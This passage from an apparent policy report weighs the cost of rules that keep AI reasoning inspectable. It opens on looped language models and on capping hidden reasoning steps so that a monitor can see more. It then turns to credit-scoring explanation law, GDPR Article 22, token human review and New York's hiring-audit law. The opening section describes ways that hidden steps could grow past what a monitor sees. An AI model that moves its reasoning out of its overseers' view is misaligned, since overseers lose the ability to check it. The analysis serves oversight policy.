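Gao, Chen and their colleagues at IQuest Research built Loopie to test whether a looped model could outperform an ordinary one in a fair comparison. Like many large models, Loopie uses only some of its parameters, the "active" ones, for each token. The team trained Loopie and an ordinary model on 800 billion tokens each, on the same hardware and for about the same time. Loopie's average score on eight tests was lower at first, but it passed the ordinary model's after roughly 600 billion tokens and stayed higher. Looped models also did better at four smaller sizes.

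Loopie's advantage is in machine time. Its layers use less memory during training, which let the researchers use larger batches and keep the chips busier. Loopie did about 42% more arithmetic than its rival in the same number of hours. By contrast, Raschka reports an estimate, based on roughly equal arithmetic, that models that run only the middle half of their layers twice need 7% to 18% less computing for the same performance.

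Neither result required much more hidden reasoning. Loopie runs 27 layers twice, for 54 steps in a row, while the ordinary model it was compared with has 48. So the developers got a better model for the same training time with only about 13% more hidden steps. Banning looping would take that gain away and make almost no difference to how much reasoning a monitor could see. Capping the number of steps at, say, 60 would let the developers keep the gain.

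The case for many more passes is weaker so far. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a varying number of passes so that users could choose how many to run. According to Raschka, its score on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight passes, while its scores in school mathematics and programming kept improving. He also describes an experiment in which looping barely changed how many facts a model could store but made it better at multi-step mathematics problems. Extra passes therefore seem to help most with the kind of reasoning that an overseer would want to see in writing.

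Even so, the largest of these models loops the least. Each extra pass uses computing that could have gone to more parameters or more training text, and the IQuest team found that looping had its greatest advantage over adding layers at two passes. They say more passes might be worthwhile where the computing to run a model is cheap. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) gives a recipe for looping more than twice, with experiments on models of about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

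### The price of keeping reasoning in text

Developers would probably lose little for now under a limit on hidden steps near today's level, because the published evidence favours two passes. It is much harder to estimate what they would lose by giving up designs that carry hidden results from one token to the next. The full-bandwidth transformer reasons in fewer tokens, which would save computing if it still did so after further training. A model that wrote 700 tokens instead of 1,000 for the same answer would use about 30% less computing for reasoning. But Raschka points out that the researchers didn't check whether making the model bigger in the usual way would have shortened its reasoning just as much.

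That check matters because ordinary progress shortens reasoning too. According to Raschka, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to perform similarly well. Requiring a certain amount of written reasoning would make developers pay to generate text their models didn't need. A rule that only stopped models from reasoning at length outside the written text would avoid that expense, but there would still be less reasoning to monitor as models improved.

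### Why the cost varies so much

A credit-scoring model can be made inspectable with little loss of capability because its inputs are facts that people chose to record and already understand, such as the number of months since a missed payment. Chen and colleagues expected most methods, including the readable ones, to perform about equally well on data like this. With 23 facts, there are only 253 pairs that could interact, so an analyst could check every one.

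A language model starts with pieces of words and has to form its own concepts. Even ten million concepts, fewer than researchers have found in models such as Claude, make about 50 trillion pairs. A fully readable model also has to give up most of the packing that Ball describes, in which concepts share units, so it would need much more computing to store the same amount of knowledge.

A requirement to keep reasoning readable limits how many hidden steps a model can take before it writes something down, but it doesn't affect the packing. The developer loses whatever capability the extra hidden steps would have added. With two passes, that loss is small. For more passes at frontier scale, only the developers could measure it, by training large models with and without the limit, and a company that wanted to avoid the rule would have a strong incentive to report a large loss.

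The loss of capability could also grow quickly. The online analysis *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, published shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, raises the concern that a developer could train a model for many passes, run it with only a few, and increase the number when a competitor catches up. Huginn already works this way on a small scale. Whether hundreds of passes would be practical in a much larger model is still an open question. If they were, a limit that reduces capability very little today could come to reduce it a lot without anyone training a new model.

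## Credit scoring: whether lenders explain in substance or in form

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, which makes this the longest-running test of a legal duty to explain decisions. Since then, points-based scores have replaced the loan officer's judgement at many lenders, and some lenders now use machine-learning models that nobody can read from start to finish. The duty applies whichever method a lender uses, and a lender with an opaque model can comply by giving an accurate post-hoc explanation.

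### What lenders must tell the people they refuse

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that writes the detailed rules under the Act. According to its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), Congress thought that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain themselves, and that applicants who knew the reasons could improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

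The detailed rules, called Regulation B, give a lender 30 days to respond to a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders may list only factors they actually considered, and may not leave out a principal one. But they don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

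The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a separate duty on anyone who uses a credit report against a person, including employers, landlords and insurers. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused for another reason, such as low income, which it must also tell the applicant.

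Most lenders can base their letters on a sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The form has a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "temporary or irregular employment" and "limited credit experience", plus a line marked "other". A lender that uses the form properly complies with the rule. If its real reason isn't on the list, it must write the reason in.

Lenders mostly can't use two of the methods of evasion that critics of mandates worry about. Adding a loan officer to an automated process doesn't remove the duty to give reasons, because the duty covers human decisions too. If an applicant passes the automated score and the loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the loan officer's review. (European privacy law applies only to certain automated decisions, a limit at issue in the EU court's SCHUFA judgment.) Developing the model abroad doesn't help either, because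 the duty attaches to the loan. The main way left to evade the duty is to comply in form only.

### Reasons from a points-based score

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 200 points, and Dana scores 165. The commentary lets the lender choose its reasons for denying her by comparing her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

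| Factor | Dana | Just passed | All applicants | Dana's gap to just passed | Dana's gap to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments on time | 55 | 60 | 88 | 5 | 33 |
| Card balances | 20 | 47 | 45 | 27 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 48 | 45 | 13 | 10 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 25 | 27 | −5 | −3 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 22 | 25 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 165 | 202 | 230 | 37 | 65 |

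If the lender gives two reasons and compares Dana with people who barely passed, it will list her card balances and her short credit history. If it compares her with all applicants, it will list her late payments and her card balances. The first list omits late payments because people who barely pass have often paid late too.

Both letters would be accurate and legal, but the one that starts with card balances is more useful to Dana because it shows her the quickest way to pass. Suppose that paying off most of her card debt would raise her points for card balances from 20 to 60. She would then score 205 and pass. The other letter starts with late payments, which she can't undo.

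Anyone with the scorecard and the averages can redo this arithmetic, so a regulator could check either letter in a few minutes.

### Reasons from a boosted-tree model

A boosted-tree model has no column of points to compare. A fact that matters a lot for one applicant may hardly matter for another, so the lender needs a separate method to work out the reasons for its decision.

Say the lender now uses a model of this kind and refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 14%. The model puts Dana's risk at 20% and a typical approved applicant's at 8%. Dana differs from the typical applicant only in her short credit history, high card balances and late payment. The short history adds 5 percentage points whatever else is in the file. High balances alone add 1 point and a late payment alone adds nothing, but the two together add 7, because borrowers with both are often in financial trouble.

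One popular method, called Shapley values, divides the 12-point gap among the three facts. It adds Dana's facts to the typical file one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each fact contributes. The late payment contributes nothing when it comes before the high balances and 6 points when it comes after, so its average is 3. The high balances contribute 1 point when they come before the late payment and 7 when they come after, so their average is 4. The short history always contributes 5.

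Another reasonable method is to start from Dana's real file and change one fact at a time to the typical value, to see how far her risk falls.

| Fact | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this fact changes | Dana's new risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 5 | 5 | 15% | Refused |
| High card balances | 4 | 7 | 13% | Approved |
| Late payment | 3 | 6 | 14% | Approved |

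The short history ranks first by Shapley values and last by the one-change method. A lender that used Shapley values would therefore lead with the only one of the three facts that could not have changed the decision by itself. Neither ranking is wrong, because Shapley values divide up the difference between Dana and a typical applicant, while the one-change method measures what changing each fact alone would do.

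Under the commentary, lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison with an average. Those two comparisons gave Dana different reasons from the same scorecard, so lenders have a lot of freedom in choosing which reasons to give.

The choice of method matters more when a model has hundreds of inputs, because the letter lists only about four reasons. Suppose five measures of card debt each add 1 point to an applicant's risk, while four unrelated facts add 1.5 points each. A lender that groups the measures will list card debt first, at 5 points, but one that treats them separately will list the four other facts and omit card debt, even though it added the most risk.

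All of this can happen to a lender acting in good faith. Post-hoc explanations can also be deliberately misleading, so someone has to check them against the model.

### What the CFPB told lenders about complex models

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that a lender may not make credit decisions with an algorithm so complicated that no one can identify the reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB said that lenders must validate post-hoc explanation methods, because these only approximate a model, and warned that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

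This was close to an inspectability mandate, though a conditional one. A lender could use any model as long as it could explain the model and show that the explanation was accurate. Lambin and Raizonville's model of audits suggests that putting this burden of proof on a firm gives it much less reason to obscure its algorithm.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that a lender may not simply tick the nearest stock reason on the sample form. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, citing "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably break the rule, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts low income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop.

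The shopping example predates modern machine learning. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit limits partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. Few customers would have guessed this, and they would not have learned it from a vague reason.

### Whether the circulars still apply

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The agency's notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, left open restoring some of them. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB restated its position on complex algorithms in May 2026 in a "Circular 2026-03". The number and content are so close to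 those of the 2022 circular that Liput may be mistaken.

The withdrawal had a limited effect. The circulars never bound lenders; they set out how the CFPB read the Act and Regulation B, and the main passages they relied on are still in the regulation and its commentary. Lenders must still give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they used, and the appendix with the sample form still warns them against ticking the closest box. FinRegLab (2026), a nonprofit that studies financial technology, described this in April 2026 as a duty that machine-learning lenders have to meet. The withdrawal did remove the explicit statement that lenders can't use a model they can't explain, along with the warning about validating post-hoc methods. A lender could still reach the same conclusion from the regulation, but a regulator has less to cite when enforcing it.

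The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, says the changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. Its list does not include the duty to give reasons.

The change on disparate impact still matters for explanations. Under the old "effects test", a lender could break the law with a model that refused far more members of one group without good reason, even if it never meant to discriminate. The agency now holds that ECOA doesn't cover this. Letters to individual applicants can't replace the test. If a model refuses twice as many women as men because it penalises short job tenure, every letter may accurately list "length of employment", but no applicant will see the pattern from her own letter, because finding it requires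 comparing results across many applicants.

In a separate May 2026 rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB dropped the requirement that lenders report their reasons for denying small-business loans. Those records could have shown whether lenders rely on a few stock reasons.

Colorado, by contrast, will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and offer a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A list of several hundred data points won't show Dana which ones mattered, but it would let her find a late payment that belongs to someone else, which a four-reason letter might not mention.

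### How well explanation tools work on credit models

Lenders that use opaque models can give true reasons for their decisions only if their explanation tools are reliable. FinRegLab and Stanford researchers studied whether they are, and *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Two of the researchers, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, also co-wrote *Unpacking the Black Box*.

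The researchers trained four models on a representative sample of American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The simplest were a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and a small neural network that used only a few of the available inputs. The others were an XGBoost model and a large neural network with hundreds of inputs. Seven companies that sell explanation tools, including Zest AI, Fiddler and H2O.ai, then ran their tools on these models. Four also supplied their own models, and the researchers added open-source explanation tools.

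The team judged the tools in three ways. Fidelity is whether a tool reliably identifies facts that relate to the model's decision. Consistency is whether different tools identify the same facts. Usability is whether the information helps someone do a job, such as telling an applicant how to improve her chances. The Dana example shows why measuring these separately makes sense. Both methods had high fidelity, since each described the model correctly, but they were inconsistent, and only one listed first a fact Dana could change to get the loan.

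Some tools found relevant information for each of the legal duties studied: explaining refusals, looking for discrimination, and managing the risk that a model fails when the economy changes. But no tool was best at everything, and the results depended on how lenders and vendors set up and monitored them. A lender therefore can't establish that its refusal letters are accurate just by buying a well-known product.

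The study shows that it is possible to get useful reasons from a complex credit model, but it is less informative about what lenders send to applicants. The companies knew that researchers would evaluate their work, while a lender writing millions of letters might choose the cheapest setup that its lawyers will accept. The data provider also hid the exact meaning of some inputs, which made it harder for the companies to use their knowledge of lending when they built models, so they might do better with a real client.

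In 2021 the French banking supervisor, the ACPR, ran a short competition in which teams tried to explain credit-risk models that they could query but not open. A supervisor faces much the same task when a bank or its supplier won't hand over a model. In a 2020 discussion paper, the ACPR had proposed four levels of explanation, from a simple account of what a system does to enough detail to replicate it, with more required for riskier uses and more expert readers. American law gives refused applicants an explanation near the bottom of that scale and leaves the more detailed levels to bank examiners.

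### What lenders built

Some lenders have responded by keeping traditional scorecards. Through interviews, FinRegLab found that others had adopted machine learning, especially for credit cards and unsecured personal loans, and that worries about explaining the models shaped "every stage of their development and use". Some of these lenders limited the complexity of their models from the start, while others built complex models and added post-hoc tools.

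A common limit is a monotonicity constraint, which lets a fact move a model's prediction in one direction only. For example, it can ensure that an extra late payment never lowers an applicant's predicted risk. Without the constraint, if people with three late payments happened to repay slightly more often in the data than people with two, the model might rate them as less risky. One of the companies in the Stanford study supplied an XGBoost model with this constraint. The model is still too large to read, but each reason drawn from it makes sense to an applicant, who can be confident that fewer late payments won't hurt her.

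The constraint is stronger evidence of real compliance than a well-written letter, because the lender has changed the model itself. It also goes further than the law requires. A lender may cite "number of late payments" without saying whether the number was too high or too low, so a lender using an unconstrained model could send a legal letter even when the model's reason would baffle the applicant.

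At least one lender has had to show a regulator the reasons behind its credit decisions. In 2019 customers accused Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, of giving women lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could identify the factors behind the decisions that customers had complained about, but the regulator criticised its customer service and transparency because customers had struggled to get a clear answer.

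When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they only partially understood it, largely because they had bought models from other companies. Many used explanation tools such as Shapley values. The survey covered all uses of AI in finance, of which lending is a small part, so it can't show how many lenders send reasons they don't understand. But it suggests that a firm can use an explanation tool and still not understand its model well.

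### What the duty changed

The duty probably slowed the adoption of machine learning in lending, at least at banks. An undated trade report, WatersTechnology's *Show your workings*, describes banks using AI in areas such as card-fraud detection, while the difficulty of explaining models to regulators and senior managers held back its use in lending. Banks don't have to give anyone four reasons for a fraud alert, which suggests that the duty contributed to the difference. But fraud systems also have to decide within seconds, and criminals keep changing their methods, so banks would have had more use for machine learning there anyway.

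Bank supervisors also expect banks to understand and test their models, whether or not an applicant asks for a reason. Nonbank lenders, whose share of the market has grown, have the same duty to give applicants reasons but face lighter supervision. If banks have been slower than nonbanks to adopt complex models, that duty can't be the whole explanation.

Some lenders may also have kept scorecards because they work. The FICO contest and the credit card tests by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess both suggest that a lender loses little accuracy by using a scorecard if its model can use enough variables, and American law has never limited the number.

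There is better evidence that the duty changed how lenders designed models, because lenders told FinRegLab that they had simplified models to make them easier to explain. But interviews can't establish how many lenders did so or how much they gave up, and lenders have an obvious reason to tell a policy researcher that they take explanations seriously.

Formal compliance is the hardest to measure, and the incentives for it are strong. An applicant who gets a plausible but wrong reason can't check it against the model, so she is unlikely to complain. If she does sue, she can recover her actual losses, but ECOA caps punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual. The rules also let a lender comply by sending a short list of factors that doesn't tell the applicant what to change. The CFPB thought the problem was real enough to warn lenders about stock reasons, but it gave no figures. A proper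 test would rerun the models behind a large random sample of letters, and only lenders and their examiners have the access to do that.

There is no sign that the duty to explain drove lenders to riskier models than they would otherwise have used. The likely harm is instead that lenders using cruder models refused some people who would have repaid, and nobody has a good estimate of how many.

All of these effects are hard to estimate because Congress imposed the duty on every lender in the country at about the same time, decades before machine learning was an option, so there is no similar group of American lenders without it to compare. From January 2027, researchers could use Colorado's law to estimate some of these effects by comparing refusals, corrections and prices there with those in neighbouring states. But the comparison may reveal little about model design, because a national bank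 is unlikely to build a separate credit model for one state.

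## European data protection law: whether firms redesign decisions to escape the rule

American lenders must give rejected applicants reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. The strictest part of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, applies only when a program decides alone, so a European firm can try to escape it by adding a person to the process. Since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, regulators, courts and researchers have learned a fair amount about what that person does.

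### What the regulation requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a program makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Recital 71, in the preamble, gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the firm needs the decision for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

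Articles 13 to 15 require a firm to tell people about automated decisions when it collects data from them (Article 13), when it gets their data from someone else (Article 14) and when they ask (Article 15). At least for decisions under Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision, but Recital 71 includes one in its list of the safeguards people should have. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a regulation but can't create a duty by themselves, so lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

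### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could ask which inputs mattered most, or whether belonging to a minority lowered an applicant's chances.

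Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the GDPR gives people a right to be informed, which is more limited than a right to explanation. They separated a general account of how a system works from the reasons for one decision. For example, a lender might tell every customer that it scores payment history, card balances and time in a job, without telling one customer that her card balances were the reason it refused her loan. Articles 13 and 14 normally require firms to provide information about automated decisions before they make a decision, so that information can only be general, and Article 15 uses the same words. Wachter and her co-authors also noted that the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but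 the final version mentions it only in a recital.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, because she can't contest a refusal without knowing what caused it. They also thought that explaining the system often explains the decision too, since someone who knows a model's rules and her own data can work out the result herself. This works for a scorecard but is of little use with a model that has millions of parameters. According to Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Selbst and Powles accepted that, on their reading, a firm cannot lawfully use a system it cannot explain.

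If the GDPR gives people a right to explanation, it already contains something close to an inspectability mandate. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that such a right would do much good, because it leaves individuals to discover that a program made the decision, ask about it, understand the answer and then complain. Most people lack the time and expertise to do this, and a single explanation can't reveal a pattern of discrimination. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that fall on firms, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

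### What the added person does

A bank that has an employee approve every refusal can argue that the program no longer decides alone, so Article 22 doesn't apply and the bank doesn't have to tell anyone about the model's logic.

Suppose the bank refuses 200,000 applicants a year and pays reviewers €30 an hour. Reviewing each refusal for 15 minutes would cost €1.5 million a year, while clicking through 50 an hour would cost €120,000. A bank that only wants to fall outside the rule will choose the cheaper review.

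Data protection authorities anticipated that firms might add a nominal human reviewer to escape Article 22. Under their 2017 guidelines, the article still applies if the reviewer simply approves every score, and a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. This is hard to check from outside, though. An employee who agrees with 99% of refusals may be approving them without review, or may be working with a very accurate model. A regulator would learn more by inserting some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the employee caught.

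The largest case so far involved decisions that no one reviewed. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Articles 22 and 13, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing.

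In a separate case, several drivers sued Uber over their dismissal for alleged fraud, and Uber replied that a team of specialists had reviewed the decisions. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2023, finding that the human review had been little more than symbolic and that Uber hadn't shown what knowledge or qualifications its reviewers had.

Outside the courts, researchers have found that human review of automated decisions is sometimes real and sometimes token. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could overrule the program, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Some had too little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their managers.

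By contrast, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff who screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow their program's risk score when it was wrong. A technical fault had given some families incorrect scores, accidentally creating the kind of test described above. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they could also see details of the family's history that gave them grounds to disagree with the score.

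Reviewers find it harder to spot a bias than an odd score. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a program. They followed a discriminatory program as readily as a fair one. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the required oversight.

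These studies suggest that token review is common, but nobody has counted how many European firms added a reviewer to escape Article 22. The Uber fine suggests that some firms didn't need to add one. It came eight years after Uber's conduct began in 2018. With enforcement that slow, a firm can ignore the rule and save even the €120,000.

An applicant whose case goes to a token reviewer is about as well off as she would be with no rule. The rule has failed, but it backfires only if the bank's managers or supervisors trust the reviewer's approval and drop some other check on the model.

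### How the SCHUFA judgment narrowed the gap

Firms could also split a decision between two companies, with one calculating a score and the other acting on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, sells banks a score that predicts how likely someone is to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It also said that only the bank had made a decision.

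On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA hadn't made the decision. The Court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban with exceptions, so a firm has to justify an automated decision even if nobody objects to it.

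The Court set no threshold for how strongly a decision must depend on a score for the rule to apply, though it noted that in this case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and 5 of every 100 with a high one, the score plainly determines the outcome. If it refuses 60 and 30, the answer is less obvious. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers had told it the score was important but not usually decisive by itself, though those customers had an obvious reason to say so.

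The reasoning also makes it harder for a company to escape the rule by adding its own human reviewer. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a program that scored jobseekers' chances of finding work. Employment counsellors made the final decisions about support, and a lower court had held that this put the program outside Article 22. The higher court sent the case back because the score could still count as an automated decision if the counsellors relied on it heavily. A firm that adds reviewers may therefore still fall under Article 22, depending on how much they rely on the system's output.

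### What the Court required of explanations

The dispute of 2016 and 2017 reached the Court in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company. She asked Dun & Bradstreet about the logic involved in the check, and it claimed the details were trade secrets.

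In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be short and easy to understand, so sending her the algorithm, a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company might tell a person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

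This resembles the method of changing one fact at a time in Dana's example. But the Court did not require this method or say how a company should prove that its explanation matches its model. As in America, a lender can therefore keep an opaque model as long as it adds an accurate post-hoc explanation.

Loredan writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* that the judgment "arguably confirmed" a right to explanation. Wachter and her co-authors were right that the articles don't mention one, but the Court interpreted the purpose of the wording much as Selbst and Powles had. Selbst and Powles also concluded that firms can't lawfully use a system they are unable to explain. That conclusion now looks stronger too, because a firm can't give customers the explanation the law requires if nobody can explain its model even roughly.

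Companies can no longer withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would expose a business secret. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

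German regulators had already fined firms for failing to explain automated decisions. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 after its program refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit record. When he asked why, the bank told him only how its scoring worked in general. The Hamburg authority fined another financial company €492,000 in 2025 for failing to explain automated refusals properly. Both regulators objected to what the firms told their customers, not to the type of model.

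The AI Act partly closes the remaining gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company or public body uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The right applies even if the program didn't decide alone, so adding a human reviewer won't remove it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main duties for those systems.

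### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules on data. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with some exceptions. The Commission's version would instead list the conditions under which firms may make such decisions.

The three conditions are the same as before, except that a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Regulators have interpreted "necessary" strictly, so an online lender that could employ people to assess applications may currently struggle to show that it needs to fully automate the assessments. The change would remove that difficulty.

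If the law made it easier to automate decisions, firms might use fewer token reviewers. A lender that could lawfully let its program decide would have less reason to pretend that a person did, and once it admitted that the decision was automated, it would owe the applicant an explanation and a chance to contest it. But lenders with careful reviewers might get rid of them too. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal moves away from a ban with limited exceptions.

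EU governments have resisted part of the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated May, opens the article with the familiar right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its preamble still states that a firm may automate a decision that a human could have made, which keeps at least some of the added freedom for firms.

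The package could also make automated decisions harder to discover. Drivers have used the right of access under Article 15 to find out how Uber treated them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal weakens workers' data rights. The Commission wanted to let firms refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, which might include a driver's request for evidence in a dismissal case. The Council's May draft would make firms show that the person had abusive intent, which is harder to do.

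None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which the two sides will negotiate. In early October the Parliament's groups still disagreed widely, according to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

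Britain has already gone further, and since February 2026 has allowed most significant automated decisions as long as the firm provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Researchers might learn how many human reviewers were there only because of Article 22 by comparing British and EU lenders over the next few years.

### Employers who decided for themselves whether the law applied

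New York City's law on hiring algorithms is an example of a rule whose scope a firm can leave without telling anyone. The city has enforced the law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions. An employer that ranks 1,000 applicants by computer and interviews the top 20 can say that its recruiters also read the résumés and gave them equal weight. The employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and doesn't have to publish that decision.

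For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law. Some may not have used a tool, some may have decided that theirs wasn't covered, and some may have ignored the law.

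An employer with a bad audit has a particular reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, since publishing the results could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The published audits may therefore come from the employers with the best results. An inspectability mandate could have the same problem if it let developers judge whether their own models were covered, because the developers with the most worrying models would gain the most from avoiding it.

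City inspectors did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. European regulators can get more evidence, because they can demand documents and anyone can ask a firm whether it made an automated decision about them.

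### The forecast that complex models would become illegal

Before the GDPR took effect, some people expected it to do far more than encourage token review. Goodman and Flaxman thought Article 22 might prohibit many of the algorithms then used for credit, insurance, advertising and recommendations. In January 2018 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos tweeted that the EU would soon require algorithms to explain their output, "making deep learning illegal". The Center for Data Innovation warned that year that the regulation would hold back AI development and use in Europe.

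Deep learning stayed legal under the GDPR, and European firms kept adopting AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 8% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2023 and 20% in 2025. The GDPR therefore did not act as anything like a ban, but these figures don't show how much AI firms would have used without it. Some economists believe it reduced investment in European start-ups.

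The forecasters overestimated how much of the economy Article 22 covered. Most targeted advertising, for example, doesn't affect people seriously enough to fall under it. They also assumed that a duty to explain would rule out models that people can't read, even though firms could keep those models and explain their outputs afterward. And nobody enforced the strict interpretation for years, since the Court didn't settle what firms have to explain until 2025. The failure of these forecasts is therefore weak evidence about a mandate that covered every use of a model and came with frequent inspections.

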